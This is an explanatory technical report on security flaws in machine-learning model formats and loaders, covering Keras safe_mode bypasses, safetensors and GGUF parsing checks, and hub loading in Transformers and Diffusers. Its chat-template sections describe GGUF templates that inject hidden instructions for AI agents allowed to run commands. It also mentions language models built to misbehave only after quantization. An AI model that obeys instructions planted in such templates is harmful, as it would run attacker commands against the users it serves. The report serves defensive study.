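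ONNX files can also refer to other files. The format is based on protocol buffers, which limit a single message to 2 GB, so larger models keep some of their tensors in separate files. For each of these tensors, the model file gives a relative path and, optionally, a starting position and a length. The loader has to check that the path stays inside the model's folder, that the requested range lies within the file, and that the length matches the tensor's shape and data type.

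Before version 1.13.0, a faulty path check in ONNX's Python package let a model make the package read files outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882). The fix was incomplete and could be bypassed in versions up to 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318). To get the contents of a private file that has been read into a tensor, the attacker also needs a way to see the model's outputs or obtain a new copy of the model.

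### What safe_mode was meant to stop

Before version 2.13, Keras loaded Lambda layers without restriction. In *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), CERT/CC warns that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute the result. Google did not consider this a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already warned about untrusted models. CERT/CC still assigned it CVE-2024-3660 to give users a reason to upgrade.

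Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, which is on by default and raises an error if an archive contains a Lambda layer with embedded code. The check originally looked for the label that marks such code in the configuration, according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*. It did not restrict the general lookup in step 2.

Digregorio and colleagues found that an archive could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer. Keras checked little more than whether the name referred to a function, then called it during loading with arguments from the file. Because the attack used no Lambda layer, `safe_mode` did not block it. The flaw, CVE-2025-1550, was the first CVE against `safe_mode`. Keras 3.9 fixed it by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

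### How safe_mode kept failing

The new list depended on everything inside Keras being harmless to call. CVE-2025-9906 showed that this was false, because Keras has a function that turns off `safe_mode`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains that an archive's configuration could call this function, after which Keras would accept Lambda code from the same archive. A related flaw, CVE-2025-8747, let an archive misuse other built-in functions to overwrite files.

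Keras 3.11.0 fixed CVE-2025-9906. The loader now also requires anything it takes from a trusted module to be of a type that Keras is designed to save, and it blocks several internal functions by name. The type requirement is probably the more durable protection, since a list of blocked functions can miss dangerous ones that its authors overlooked.

CVE-2025-9905 concerned the older HDF5 files. Keras handed `.h5` files to its older code without passing along the `safe_mode=True` setting and gave no warning, although a user could reasonably assume that the setting applied to any file being loaded. In the original report, included in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the reporter acknowledges that the documentation limited the setting to the newer format, but says that none of the several colleagues they asked, all cybersecurity researchers, expected Keras to ignore it silently.

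The reporter proposed that Keras raise an error when `safe_mode` was used with a file in an old format. Instead, the developers made version 3.11.3 apply the restrictions to those files too. PyTorch's tar flaw had the same cause, an old format that bypassed the new check.

CVE-2026-1462 showed that `safe_mode` had to stop more than Python code. Keras has a layer called TFSMLayer that wraps a TensorFlow SavedModel. The configuration contains only the path to the SavedModel, but the loader loaded whatever graph it found there, even in safe mode. The attacker's code could then run during inference, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026). An archive with no embedded Python could therefore do everything that Zhu and colleagues had found TensorFlow graphs could do. Keras 3.13.2 fixed this, according to its release notes, by refusing to rebuild a TFSMLayer unless the user has explicitly turned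 the protection off.

A default value caused CVE-2026-12481. The setting can be on, off or unset. Keras's main loading function turns it on by default, but functions that copy a model or rebuild one layer from its configuration can leave it unset. The check raised an error only if the value counted as true, and Python treats an unset value as false, so Keras behaved as if the user had disabled the protection.

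The security company Corgea compared the source code before and after the fix. Keras now treats every value except an explicit "off" as "on". Corgea found the faulty line in versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists far more versions as affected, including everything before 3.12.3. It lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed. Programs that only load whole archives with the default setting should not have been exposed to this flaw.

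A layer that embeds a PyTorch model caused a similar problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-368* (2026) records that in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, an archive containing this layer could run code when loaded, despite `safe_mode`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026) describes a later flaw that let the same layer load an unrestricted pickle without the user's explicit permission. A format is only as restricted as the least restricted format its components can open, and Keras has components that open SavedModels and pickles.

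### Weights and file names inside the archive

`safe_mode` applies when Keras rebuilds objects, not when it reads weights. HDF5 files, like ONNX files, can refer to data stored elsewhere, and Keras followed those references. In CVE-2026-1669, a malicious weights file could make Keras copy a local file's bytes into the model's tensors. VersionEye's *Python/keras/3.13.1* notes that someone could then recover the bytes from the model's predictions or from a newly saved copy. The risk is greatest for a service that loads models from strangers and gives them the results.

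Keras 3.13.2 blocks external links in HDF5 files. According to the release notes for version 3.12.2, an update to an earlier release line, the developers also had to block virtual datasets, which are another way for an HDF5 file to use outside data, and extend the checks to old `.h5` files.

Loaders also need to check the declared size of an array, since a small file can declare one that needs many gigabytes of memory. Keras's developers first added a check to a tool for editing archives, but the ordinary loader still lacked it. Debian's *CVE-2026-12570* describes how a malicious archive opened with that loader could exhaust a machine's memory and get the process killed.

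Even layer names can be dangerous, because Keras uses them to build directory paths. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12479* (2026) records that Keras 3.14.0 did not ensure these paths stayed inside the temporary working directory, so loading or saving a model could affect files elsewhere. None of these three flaws requires the loader to call a function specified in the file, so restricting step 2 more tightly would not have prevented them.

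### How other frameworks compare

Digregorio and colleagues examined the ways of saving models recommended in the documentation of the five most widely used frameworks in a 2022 survey (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost). They classified 13 options. Six, including SavedModel and unrestricted pickle, offer no real protection. Three store only weights, so the user has to get the architecture separately, possibly as code from the same untrusted source.

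The other four can restore a whole model and have some security features. ONNX and XGBoost's JSON format limit what a model can contain. XGBoost models all have the same basic structure, which the library already knows. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, and Keras with `safe_mode` allow much more varied content and depend on checks for security.

The researchers searched the code of Keras and Skops by hand and found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in each, all of which allowed arbitrary code execution during loading. They did not search ONNX or XGBoost this way because neither is advertised as secure, so the study does not show that those formats have fewer flaws. It does support the conclusion that a JSON file is not necessarily safe.

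Skops requires the user to approve any unfamiliar types before it loads a file. Because of two flaws, a user could approve something harmless and the loader would load something else. One check verified an object's class but not which of its attributes the loader would fetch. The other approved a full name, but the loader used only part of it. Version 0.12.0 made the checks match what the loader does. A third flaw was in a tool that writes documentation for models. If a file was not in the Skops format, the tool silently used a pickle-based loader instead. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit this explicitly.

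Of the five model hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. With its permission, the researchers uploaded exploits for all six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three of the exploits "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one never received a final label. None of the hub's scanners supported the file type of the two "Safe" exploits, so the hub labeled them without analyzing them. It also labeled two models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe".

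### What users believe about safe_mode

People disagree about whether `safe_mode` is supposed to be dependable. When the Milan researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" anymore. The team added that the Keras developers might disagree, and those developers did accept the report and fix the flaw. Google's view is easier to defend technically because the setting has needed so many separate repairs, but its name and the fact that it is on by default give people reason to rely on it.

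The researchers tested this by surveying machine-learning practitioners. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact without mentioning that the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Each person saw four short scripts, rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them, and explained any discomfort.

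| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the effect was about twice as large for Keras (0.87 versus 0.42). Four of the eight people who still worried with `safe_mode` on were cybersecurity specialists. The other four made up about 9% of the 44 participants who weren't specialists.

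Some of the extra comfort is justified, because both settings block common attacks. But far fewer people worried about `weights_only=False` than about `safe_mode=False`, although the PyTorch setting permits unrestricted pickle. The most likely explanation is that turning off something called "safe" sounds dangerous, while `weights_only` sounds like a choice about file contents. The PyTorch users also learned that they would have to supply the model's code separately, which may have made the restricted option less reassuring. With 53 self-selected participants, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the shift for Keras is too large to be explained by chance.

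Users also have to install the fixes. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but versions 2.15.0 and 2.13.1, both from 2023, came next with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### Monitoring a model while it loads and runs

All these checks look for danger in a file's contents. Another approach is to run the model and watch what it does to the computer. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, base their analysis on the observation that models built with the same framework interact with the operating system in very similar ways. A text editor and a web browser open files or network connections for different reasons, but two Keras models load in almost the same way. A model that contacts a server while loading from a local file is therefore suspicious, whatever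 its format.

The tool RE-MOAT treats loading and inference as separate phases, each with its own list of expected actions. It first completes the framework's routine setup so that this activity doesn't distort the results. During the monitored phase, it intercepts every system call (a program's request to the operating system) and translates it into an action, such as reading a particular file or starting a process. It reports any action that isn't on that phase's list.

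The researchers built the lists by running 600 benign models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checking each new kind of action by hand. The lists are short, with four to 21 entries for each combination of framework and phase, and none covers training. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks in the main test: the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues, four that used TFSMLayer before its flaw was public, and 23 based on eight CVEs in Keras and PyTorch. The researchers had finished the lists before running any malicious model, so the test reasonably simulates encountering a new vulnerability. However, the test is less varied than one might expect from 31 attacks, because they exploit different flaws but pursue the same four goals, and RE-MOAT examines only their effects on the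 computer.

In a larger test, the tool loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. Manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Such a low false-alarm rate would make the tool practical for a hub, since a 1% rate would have produced about 780 false warnings in this test. Nobody inspected the unflagged models, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The researchers also left out 10,815 models, about 12% of the total, because these needed additional software.

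The researchers then compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 of the benign and malicious pickle models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. It made no mistakes under the researchers' own definition of an attack, but under the original labels it missed 21 of 80 malicious models (26%). Most of the 21 only print a message, which does no harm to the computer. A hub looking for working malware can ignore them, but a user who wants to know whether a file contains unexpected code would want a warning.

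RE-MOAT is fast enough to be practical. On a laptop, setup took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on average, and monitoring added at most about 3.2 seconds. Like ModelTracer, it needs an isolated machine. Its greater weakness is that it has no defense against a model designed to appear harmless while monitored.

The Hugging Face test also covered only loading, so it would have missed any SavedModel-style attack that runs only during inference. Adding a trial prediction would help, but one prediction runs only the parts of a graph that its input reaches. A sandbox that blocks access to the network and private files for as long as a model is in service also restricts malicious operations that the trial missed.

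## Weight files without code: safetensors and GGUF

Keras and PyTorch model files can refer to classes and functions, so both frameworks have to restrict what a file can call. Safetensors and GGUF files contain only tensors, descriptions of those tensors and some text, and they cannot specify a Python function for the loader to call. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as an alternative to pickle, which many popular models still use. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The developers of llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers, introduced GGUF in August 2023 (PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*).

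### How the safetensors loader checks 48 bytes

A safetensors file begins with an 8-byte number that gives the length of the header in bytes. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and two offsets. The tensors' raw bytes fill the rest of the file. According to the Safetensors documentation, the offsets count from the start of this raw data.

Suppose a file contains only the 3 by 4 float32 tensor from the first section, under the name `w`. The header gives the type F32, the shape [3, 4] and the offsets [0, 48]. This JSON text takes up 57 bytes, which the library pads with spaces to 64, so the file has 8 + 64 + 48 = 120 bytes. The Safetensors source code checks it roughly as follows:

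1. The loader reads N and rejects the file if N is over 100 million or the header would extend past the end of the file.
2. It parses the JSON and sorts the tensors by offset. The first tensor must start at 0, and every other tensor must start exactly where the previous one ended.
3. It calculates each tensor's size from the shape and data type, and returns an error if a multiplication overflows. Here the size is 3 × 4 × 32 = 384 bits, or 48 bytes.
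4. It compares this size with the distance between the two offsets, 48 − 0.
5. It adds the 8 bytes, the header and the last offset, and requires the total to equal the length of the file. Here, 8 + 64 + 48 = 120.

The last two steps are both necessary. If the header gave the shape as [3, 5], the tensor would need 60 bytes and step 4 would reject the file. If the file's author also changed the second offset to 60, step 4 would succeed, but step 5 would fail because the file has only 120 bytes instead of the required 132. PyTorch's restricted pickle loader lacked such a comparison in CVE-2026-24747.

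The header has no strides, so the loader doesn't need the stride formula from the first section. Each tensor fills its own range of bytes, and no two ranges can overlap.

### The 2023 audit

In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits found that the library still lacked step 5 and the overflow check in step 3. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes their audit, which covered the official Rust library and its Python bindings. The consultants read the code, ran analysis tools and wrote tests that saved and reloaded random tensors. They reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

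Without step 5, anyone could append data to a safetensors file and it would still load. One file could then be valid in two formats, and two programs could read it as different models. The consultants demonstrated the idea with their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive. A file that was too short also passed the checks, but the library stopped with an error when a program tried to read the missing tensor.

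That last result depended on Rust, which checks every array index by default, so a missing size check usually stops the program. In C++, the same mistake could have let the program read memory outside the file. Dahlgren and colleagues found no code in the main library that turned off Rust's protections, and only a little in the Python bindings.

By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth was that the library accepts tensors with a dimension of size zero. The developers banned these tensors, then reversed the change because PyTorch saves them. Operators therefore still have to handle empty tensors from safetensors files.

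Some of the nine fixes only changed documentation or added warnings. For example, Hugging Face clarified the format's documentation on headers that list the same tensor name twice, but other developers don't have to follow it. JSON has no fixed rule for duplicate names. The official safetensors library rejects the file, Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the second entry, and one popular Go parser uses the first. Programs with their own safetensors readers could therefore load different weights from the same file.

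The consultants also examined a script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The converted file is safe to load, but the script loaded the original pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt.

Kellas and colleagues refer to "independent security audits" of safetensors, but the two documents they cite are this audit and its sponsors' announcement. The announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reports that the consultants found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The title slightly overstates what two person-weeks of work on one version can show, though the text includes the caveat that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The developers have since changed the size calculation to support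 elements smaller than a byte, which is why step 3 counts bits, and they plan to load tensors directly onto GPUs. The audit covers neither change, but the format is simple enough that a reviewer can still read the central checks in an afternoon.

### Counts, lengths and offsets in GGUF

A program can run a language model from a single GGUF file because the file contains settings such as the number of layers, the vocabulary and the name of the architecture, as well as the weights. The program, known as the runtime, already includes the code for each architecture it supports, so the file needs only the architecture's name.

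Mintlify's reference for the format describes the layout. The table shows what a parser has to check in each part.

| Part of the file | What the file's author chooses | What the parser has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The number of tensors and of metadata entries | The counts are plausible before the parser reserves memory for them |
| Metadata | Names, value types, and the lengths of texts and lists | Each type is known and each value ends inside the file |
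| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, dimensions (at most four), data type and offset | The size doesn't overflow and the tensor lies inside the data region |
| Data region | The raw bytes | The file is long enough |

Most of these numbers are 64 bits wide, so a tiny file can declare a string or array far larger than the machine's memory. GGUF also stores strings without the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C, so a C function that expects this byte could keep reading into the memory after the string.

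A GGUF file gives only each tensor's starting offset, and the parser has to calculate where the tensor ends. The 3 by 4 tensor would start at 0 and end at 48. Offsets must normally be multiples of 32, so the next tensor would start at 64, after 16 bytes of padding. GGML, the library underneath llama.cpp, is written in C and C++ (Hugging Face's *GGUF*), which lack Rust's automatic checks, so the parser has to do this arithmetic correctly for every tensor.

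llama.cpp's developers write many of these checks as assertions. Searchfox, a site for browsing source code, shows the copy of the parser in Firefox. Before it returns an element of a list, the code asserts that the stored data is long enough to contain that element. As with TensorFlow's CHECK, a failed assertion stops the whole program. A copy in another program also needs its own updates when somebody fixes the original.

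Different readers for the same format can also have different checks. According to a researcher's comment in Hugging Face's *Illegal or restricted content*, llama.cpp's C++ parser limits the length of strings and arrays, but its Python reader did not. The researcher had uploaded a small file to demonstrate the resulting denial of service, and another user had reported it as malicious. The comment is weak evidence because it is the uploader's own account and doesn't mention a completed fix. The mistake is plausible, though, since developers have to repeat every limit in each reader.

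### A day of fuzzing without a crash

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested GGUF parsing in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a study of software for running language models at home. They first altered specific fields in valid files, including tensor dimensions, offsets and allocation sizes, while keeping the overall layout intact. A parser reads much further into such a file than into random bytes, so the test reaches checks deep in the code. The parser rejected all of these files.

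The researchers then ran AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for 24 hours. It started from valid files and called the parser more than 12 million times. AddressSanitizer checked for memory errors, and a second sanitizer checked for undefined behavior in C++, such as signed integer overflow. Neither reported a problem, the parser never crashed, and no malformed file reached model initialization.

This is decent evidence that the tested version has no flaws that are easy to reach from a valid file, but much weaker evidence that a determined attacker would find none. If the 12 million inputs had been independent random samples, zero crashes would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one input in 4 million causes a crash (3 ÷ 12 million). But a fuzzer's inputs are closely related, and an attacker who studies the source code needs only one file that works. The number of calls also doesn't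 show how much of the parser the fuzzer reached.

Ibrahim and colleagues similarly limit their claim to the files, software configuration and mutations they tested. Because no malformed file got past the parser, the experiment hardly tested how later code handles unusual but accepted values. The study found serious problems elsewhere, including in llama.cpp's network server, so a sound parser doesn't make the rest of the program secure.

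### Chat templates

One piece of GGUF metadata, the chat template, is a short program in the template language Jinja2 and can contain conditions and loops. A language model takes a single stretch of text as input, so the runtime uses the template to combine the messages in a conversation and mark who wrote each one. The runtime applies the template before every reply, and the user normally doesn't see the template's output.

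Nearly all GGUF models have a template, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which counted 156,838 such models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Models in safetensors format usually have one too, in a separate file.

The harm a malicious template can do depends on the software that runs it. C++ runtimes use a restricted template engine without Python, so the usual ways of reaching the operating system from a template do not work there. SGLang, a model server, used Jinja2's ordinary Python engine rather than a sandboxed one for one of its functions. Cyber Security News reports that a malicious GGUF model could therefore run code on the server (CVE-2026-5760). A better parser would not have prevented this, because the GGUF file could be well-formed.

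Even in a restricted engine, a template can add hidden instructions to the conversation, as Pillar Security demonstrated in 2025. The company notes that anyone who reads a template can spot the added logic, but that people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code. It found around 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision. A hub could realistically review that many templates, especially if it first compared each one with the original developer's.

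### The five malicious models of November 2026

In late November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Düzgün first published the finding on Malspark's website in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The table uses the download figures from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a later report based on the same research.

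| Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the files contained | What had to happen for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from one account | 1,946 | A Windows trojan after the last tensor, and later a template that made the model ask the user to run a command | The user ran the command |
| Three from another account | 482 | A template with hidden instructions for AI agents | An agent had permission to run commands and followed the instructions |

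The attacks depended on a person or agent trusting text that the template had influenced, not on a parser flaw. Runtimes such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the header and tensor table point to, so they ignored the trojan, and loading the model did nothing harmful by itself.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the scan found. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges. Nobody knows how many users ran the command. The first account uploaded its models with harmless templates and didn't change the templates until 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before then received the trojan without the template meant to activate it. A hub therefore can't rely on scanning models only when they are first uploaded.

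Step 5 in the safetensors loader, the check Trail of Bits asked for in 2023, would have rejected the two files with the trojan because it doesn't allow any data after the last tensor. It would not have stopped the hidden instructions, which an attacker could also put in the template file that accompanies a safetensors model.

Düzgün also released a tool that examines GGUF files without running them and rebuilds them without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. Removing the data is more reliable than trying to recognize malware, because a model doesn't need bytes that no tensor covers. ThreatRoundup recommends replacing embedded templates with reviewed versions.

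By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) reported that one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where the page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen had compared the file's digital fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

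### Risks that remain without code

If the developer of the photo service replaced its pickle checkpoint with a safetensors file, the author of the weights could no longer run code at startup just by naming a function. An attacker would instead need a flaw in the loader or in the code that uses the tensors. This protection is stronger than `weights_only` or `safe_mode` because it doesn't depend on an allowlist or on remembering the right setting.

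As with other formats, a tensor in a valid safetensors or GGUF file can still have a shape that doesn't suit the operator that receives it. The settings in a GGUF file also affect the sizes of the tensors that the runtime creates.

The weights themselves can be malicious too. Any 48 bytes can be read as 12 float32 values, which may include infinities and NaNs (values that aren't numbers), so no format check can tell whether an attacker trained the model to misbehave. Testing the model's behavior helps, but testing only the original model would miss some attacks. Researchers have built language models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after conversion to GGUF's smaller number types.

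A safetensors file doesn't define the model's architecture, so a model with an unusual architecture may come with its own Python files. Running them can be as dangerous as loading an unrestricted pickle.

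## Loading a model from a hub or through another library

Many developers load a model by giving its name to a library instead of opening a checkpoint or safetensors file themselves. A one-line call downloads the files, builds the model and loads the weights. The model's publisher can influence each step.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the developer of the photo service replaces its classifier with one from Hugging Face. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models and many other kinds, needs only one call to a function named `from_pretrained`, with a name such as `some-lab/photo-classifier`. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces this call through the library's source code. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, do the same for Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images,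 video and audio. The two libraries work in roughly the same way:

| Step | What the library does | What the publisher controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the name | Finds the repository and, by default, its newest commit (saved version) | Which files that commit contains, at any time |
| 2. Fetch the configuration | Downloads a JSON file that describes the model | Every field in the file |
| 3. Choose a class | Matches the description to a class in the library or to custom code | The choice of class and its settings |
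| 4. Import custom code | Downloads Python files and imports them, if the user has agreed | The code, which starts running on import |
| 5. Read the weights | Opens a safetensors or pickle file | The contents, and which formats are available |

Only step 4 is meant to run the publisher's code. Step 5 can also run it if the weights are in a pickle file and the library loads that file without restrictions.

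A Diffusers model has several components, such as a tokenizer that splits the user's text into pieces and a decoder that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels. Each component has its own folder and settings, so the library repeats much of the loading process for each one.

### Asking before running code

Transformers and Diffusers have a `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. If a repository needs custom code, the library stops with an error message that includes the file's name, a link to it and instructions to turn on the setting to continue. The user is supposed to read the code before doing so.

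However, turning the setting on permits whatever code the library downloads, which may not be the code the user read. Transformers normally records the commit in step 2 and uses it for the remaining files. Zaban and Shani found that some parts of the library dropped this commit and fetched the newest code instead. If the publisher had changed the code in between, Transformers printed a warning but still ran the new version. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

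PyTorch Hub, an older way of sharing models through GitHub, always runs the publisher's code to load a model. PyTorch downloads the repository, imports its `hubconf.py` script and calls the entry-point function that the user named. The `trust_repo` setting can make PyTorch prompt the user for confirmation before it uses an unfamiliar repository. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect the user, because the script runs before anything reads the weights.

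### The Transformers flaw disclosed in June 2026

CVE-2026-4372 let a publisher run code even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Transformers copied every field of the downloaded configuration into an object in memory, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these internal fields selected the code for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate different parts of a text to each other. Transformers can download faster attention kernels from the hub as Python packages, and it did so without checking `trust_remote_code`. A malicious configuration could therefore make it download and import a package of the attacker's choice.

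The developers had partly anticipated the danger. Transformers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and overwrote the public version of the field when loading one. But it didn't check the internal field during loading, which was the check needed to guard against an untrusted model.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 with two changes. Transformers now ignores that internal field and a similar one in downloaded configurations. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. Pluto Security points out that the first change depends on developers identifying every dangerous field, and that a list of permitted fields would be safer. The second change is more reliable because it applies however the kernel's name reaches the loader.

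According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security gives a more convincing range because it identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable code.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeats Pluto Security's estimate that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times in about six months. That figure greatly overstates the exposure. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, so even if each one accompanied a vulnerable copy of Transformers, that would be

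1.7 ÷ 232 ≈ 0.7%

of the downloads. Pluto Security argues that the people who install `kernels` are especially attractive targets, since they often run GPU servers with access to company credentials. That is plausible, and one download can also end up on many servers. But Pluto Security doesn't report any attacks that used the flaw.

Users were unlikely to learn that the update was urgent. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report, but the release notes mentioned a security problem only in a list of kernel-related changes. The CVE appeared 81 days later. At that point, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

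NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a second flaw from the same month, in how Transformers 5.2.0 loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration and used it when loading a model inside the main one. The publisher could therefore allow remote code to run even if the user had explicitly refused.

Pluto Security advises loading models in isolated processes without credentials or outgoing network access, whatever the library's settings. This would limit the damage from both flaws, although users would have to download the files beforehand.

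### Three CVEs in Diffusers

Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran published findings on Diffusers in July 2026. In versions before 0.38.0, the library checked for custom code while downloading a repository. Another part of the library then searched the downloaded files for custom code and imported it. If the check missed code that the later search found, the code ran without the user's consent.

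| CVE | Why the check missed the code | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the later search used different rules to find custom code | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the check and the rest of the download | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check examined the wrong repository, or didn't run because the model was already on disk | 8.8 |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) attributes the vulnerability's three variants to a check in the download function instead of where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the loading step. This is a better fix than patching each variant separately, because custom code has to pass through that step wherever it comes from.

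The severity scores don't reliably indicate what a user had to do for an attack to succeed. CVE-2026-44827 required only an ordinary call to load a malicious repository. Two of the three variants of CVE-2026-44513 have the same score, but they required the user to name the attacker's repository as the source of the custom code. A user who did that arguably chose to run the code, although the library was supposed to require permission first.

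CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two events. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the publisher had only about 0.3 seconds to change the repository. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, notes that the attack also required a first download, with no files already on the user's machine. A publisher would therefore have been unlikely to succeed against any particular person, but more likely to succeed against at least one of a popular model's many users.

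The affected versions are slightly uncertain. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists all versions before 0.38.0 as affected, while Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* names version 0.37.0. Upgrading to 0.38.0 fixes all three CVEs.

### Libraries that turn off PyTorch's protection

PyTorch's restricted loader is on by default, but a library that calls `torch.load` can turn it off for its users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this by setting `weights_only=False` when it loads a language model. A malicious file can then run code even with the newest version of PyTorch, and the person calling Flair's function doesn't see the setting.

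The *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-3071 and gives it a severity score of 8.4. The flaw affected every version of Flair from 0.4.1 to the latest at the time. HiddenLayer emailed Flair's developers in December 2025 and February 2026, received no reply, and published the report on 26 February, when there was still no fix.

Flair's developers probably can't just switch the setting. The library's loader expects the file to contain both the weights and a dictionary object for the text, and in the PickleBall experiment the restricted loader rejected all 18 Flair models. The developers would have to permit the classes these models need or store the same information in simpler types.

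Removing a feature doesn't always remove the flaw either. An earlier CVE listed Flair 0.15.0 as fixed because that version dropped support for clustering models. But NVD's *CVE-2026-76843* (2026) reports that the official packages for 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 still contain the clustering file and its unsafe loader. A program can still import the file directly, so a scanner that relied on the earlier record would wrongly report these versions as safe.

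Stanza, Stanford's library for analyzing text in many languages, tried the restricted loader first. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-54499*, if that loader raised an unpickling error, Stanza loaded the file again without restrictions. The file's author could therefore force the unsafe load by causing that error. Stanza fixed this in version 1.12.2. The fallback was presumably there to keep old models working, which is also why many people turn the restriction off by hand.

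HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) traces the flaw in Keras's layer for embedding PyTorch models to the same setting. Keras can load a model directly from a Hugging Face address, so the victim didn't need to download the file first.

### How a user's path reached an unsafe loader

In Flair, the program's developer usually chooses which file to load. LLaMA-Factory lets users choose it through a web interface. The flaw CVE-2025-53002 begins with a field in that interface for the path to an adapter's extra weights.

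The adapter path can point to files from a remote source, such as a Hugging Face repository. LLaMA-Factory passes this path from its web interface through the training code to the model loader, which opens the adapter with `torch.load`. Dong and colleagues list seven points along this route, none of which ensures that the file is safe to deserialize. Anyone who can use the web interface can therefore run code on the server by choosing a malicious adapter. An honest user can also run malicious code by accident by choosing a stranger's adapter.

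Each function on this route looks reasonable when read alone, because an interface has to accept a path and a loader has to open a file. A reader can see the mistake only by tracing the path from the interface to the loader and checking who chose it.

ms-swift has the same weakness with a less direct route. Its web interface builds a command containing the adapter's path and asks the operating system to run it. The command starts a new process, which eventually opens the adapter with `torch.load`. A tool that traces only function calls would lose the path at the system command, because no function in the interface calls the loader.

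In both projects, the restricted loader would block ordinary malicious pickles, and accepting only safetensors adapters would avoid pickle altogether. PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted loader by default, so a server's exposure can also depend on its PyTorch version.

### How InfraScope searched for similar flaws

InfraScope, Dong and colleagues' system of AI agents, found the ms-swift flaw by starting from the one in LLaMA-Factory. It works in three stages:

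1. One agent describes the known flaw, including where the attacker's data enters, how it travels and which check is missing. It also divides the target project into modules by function.
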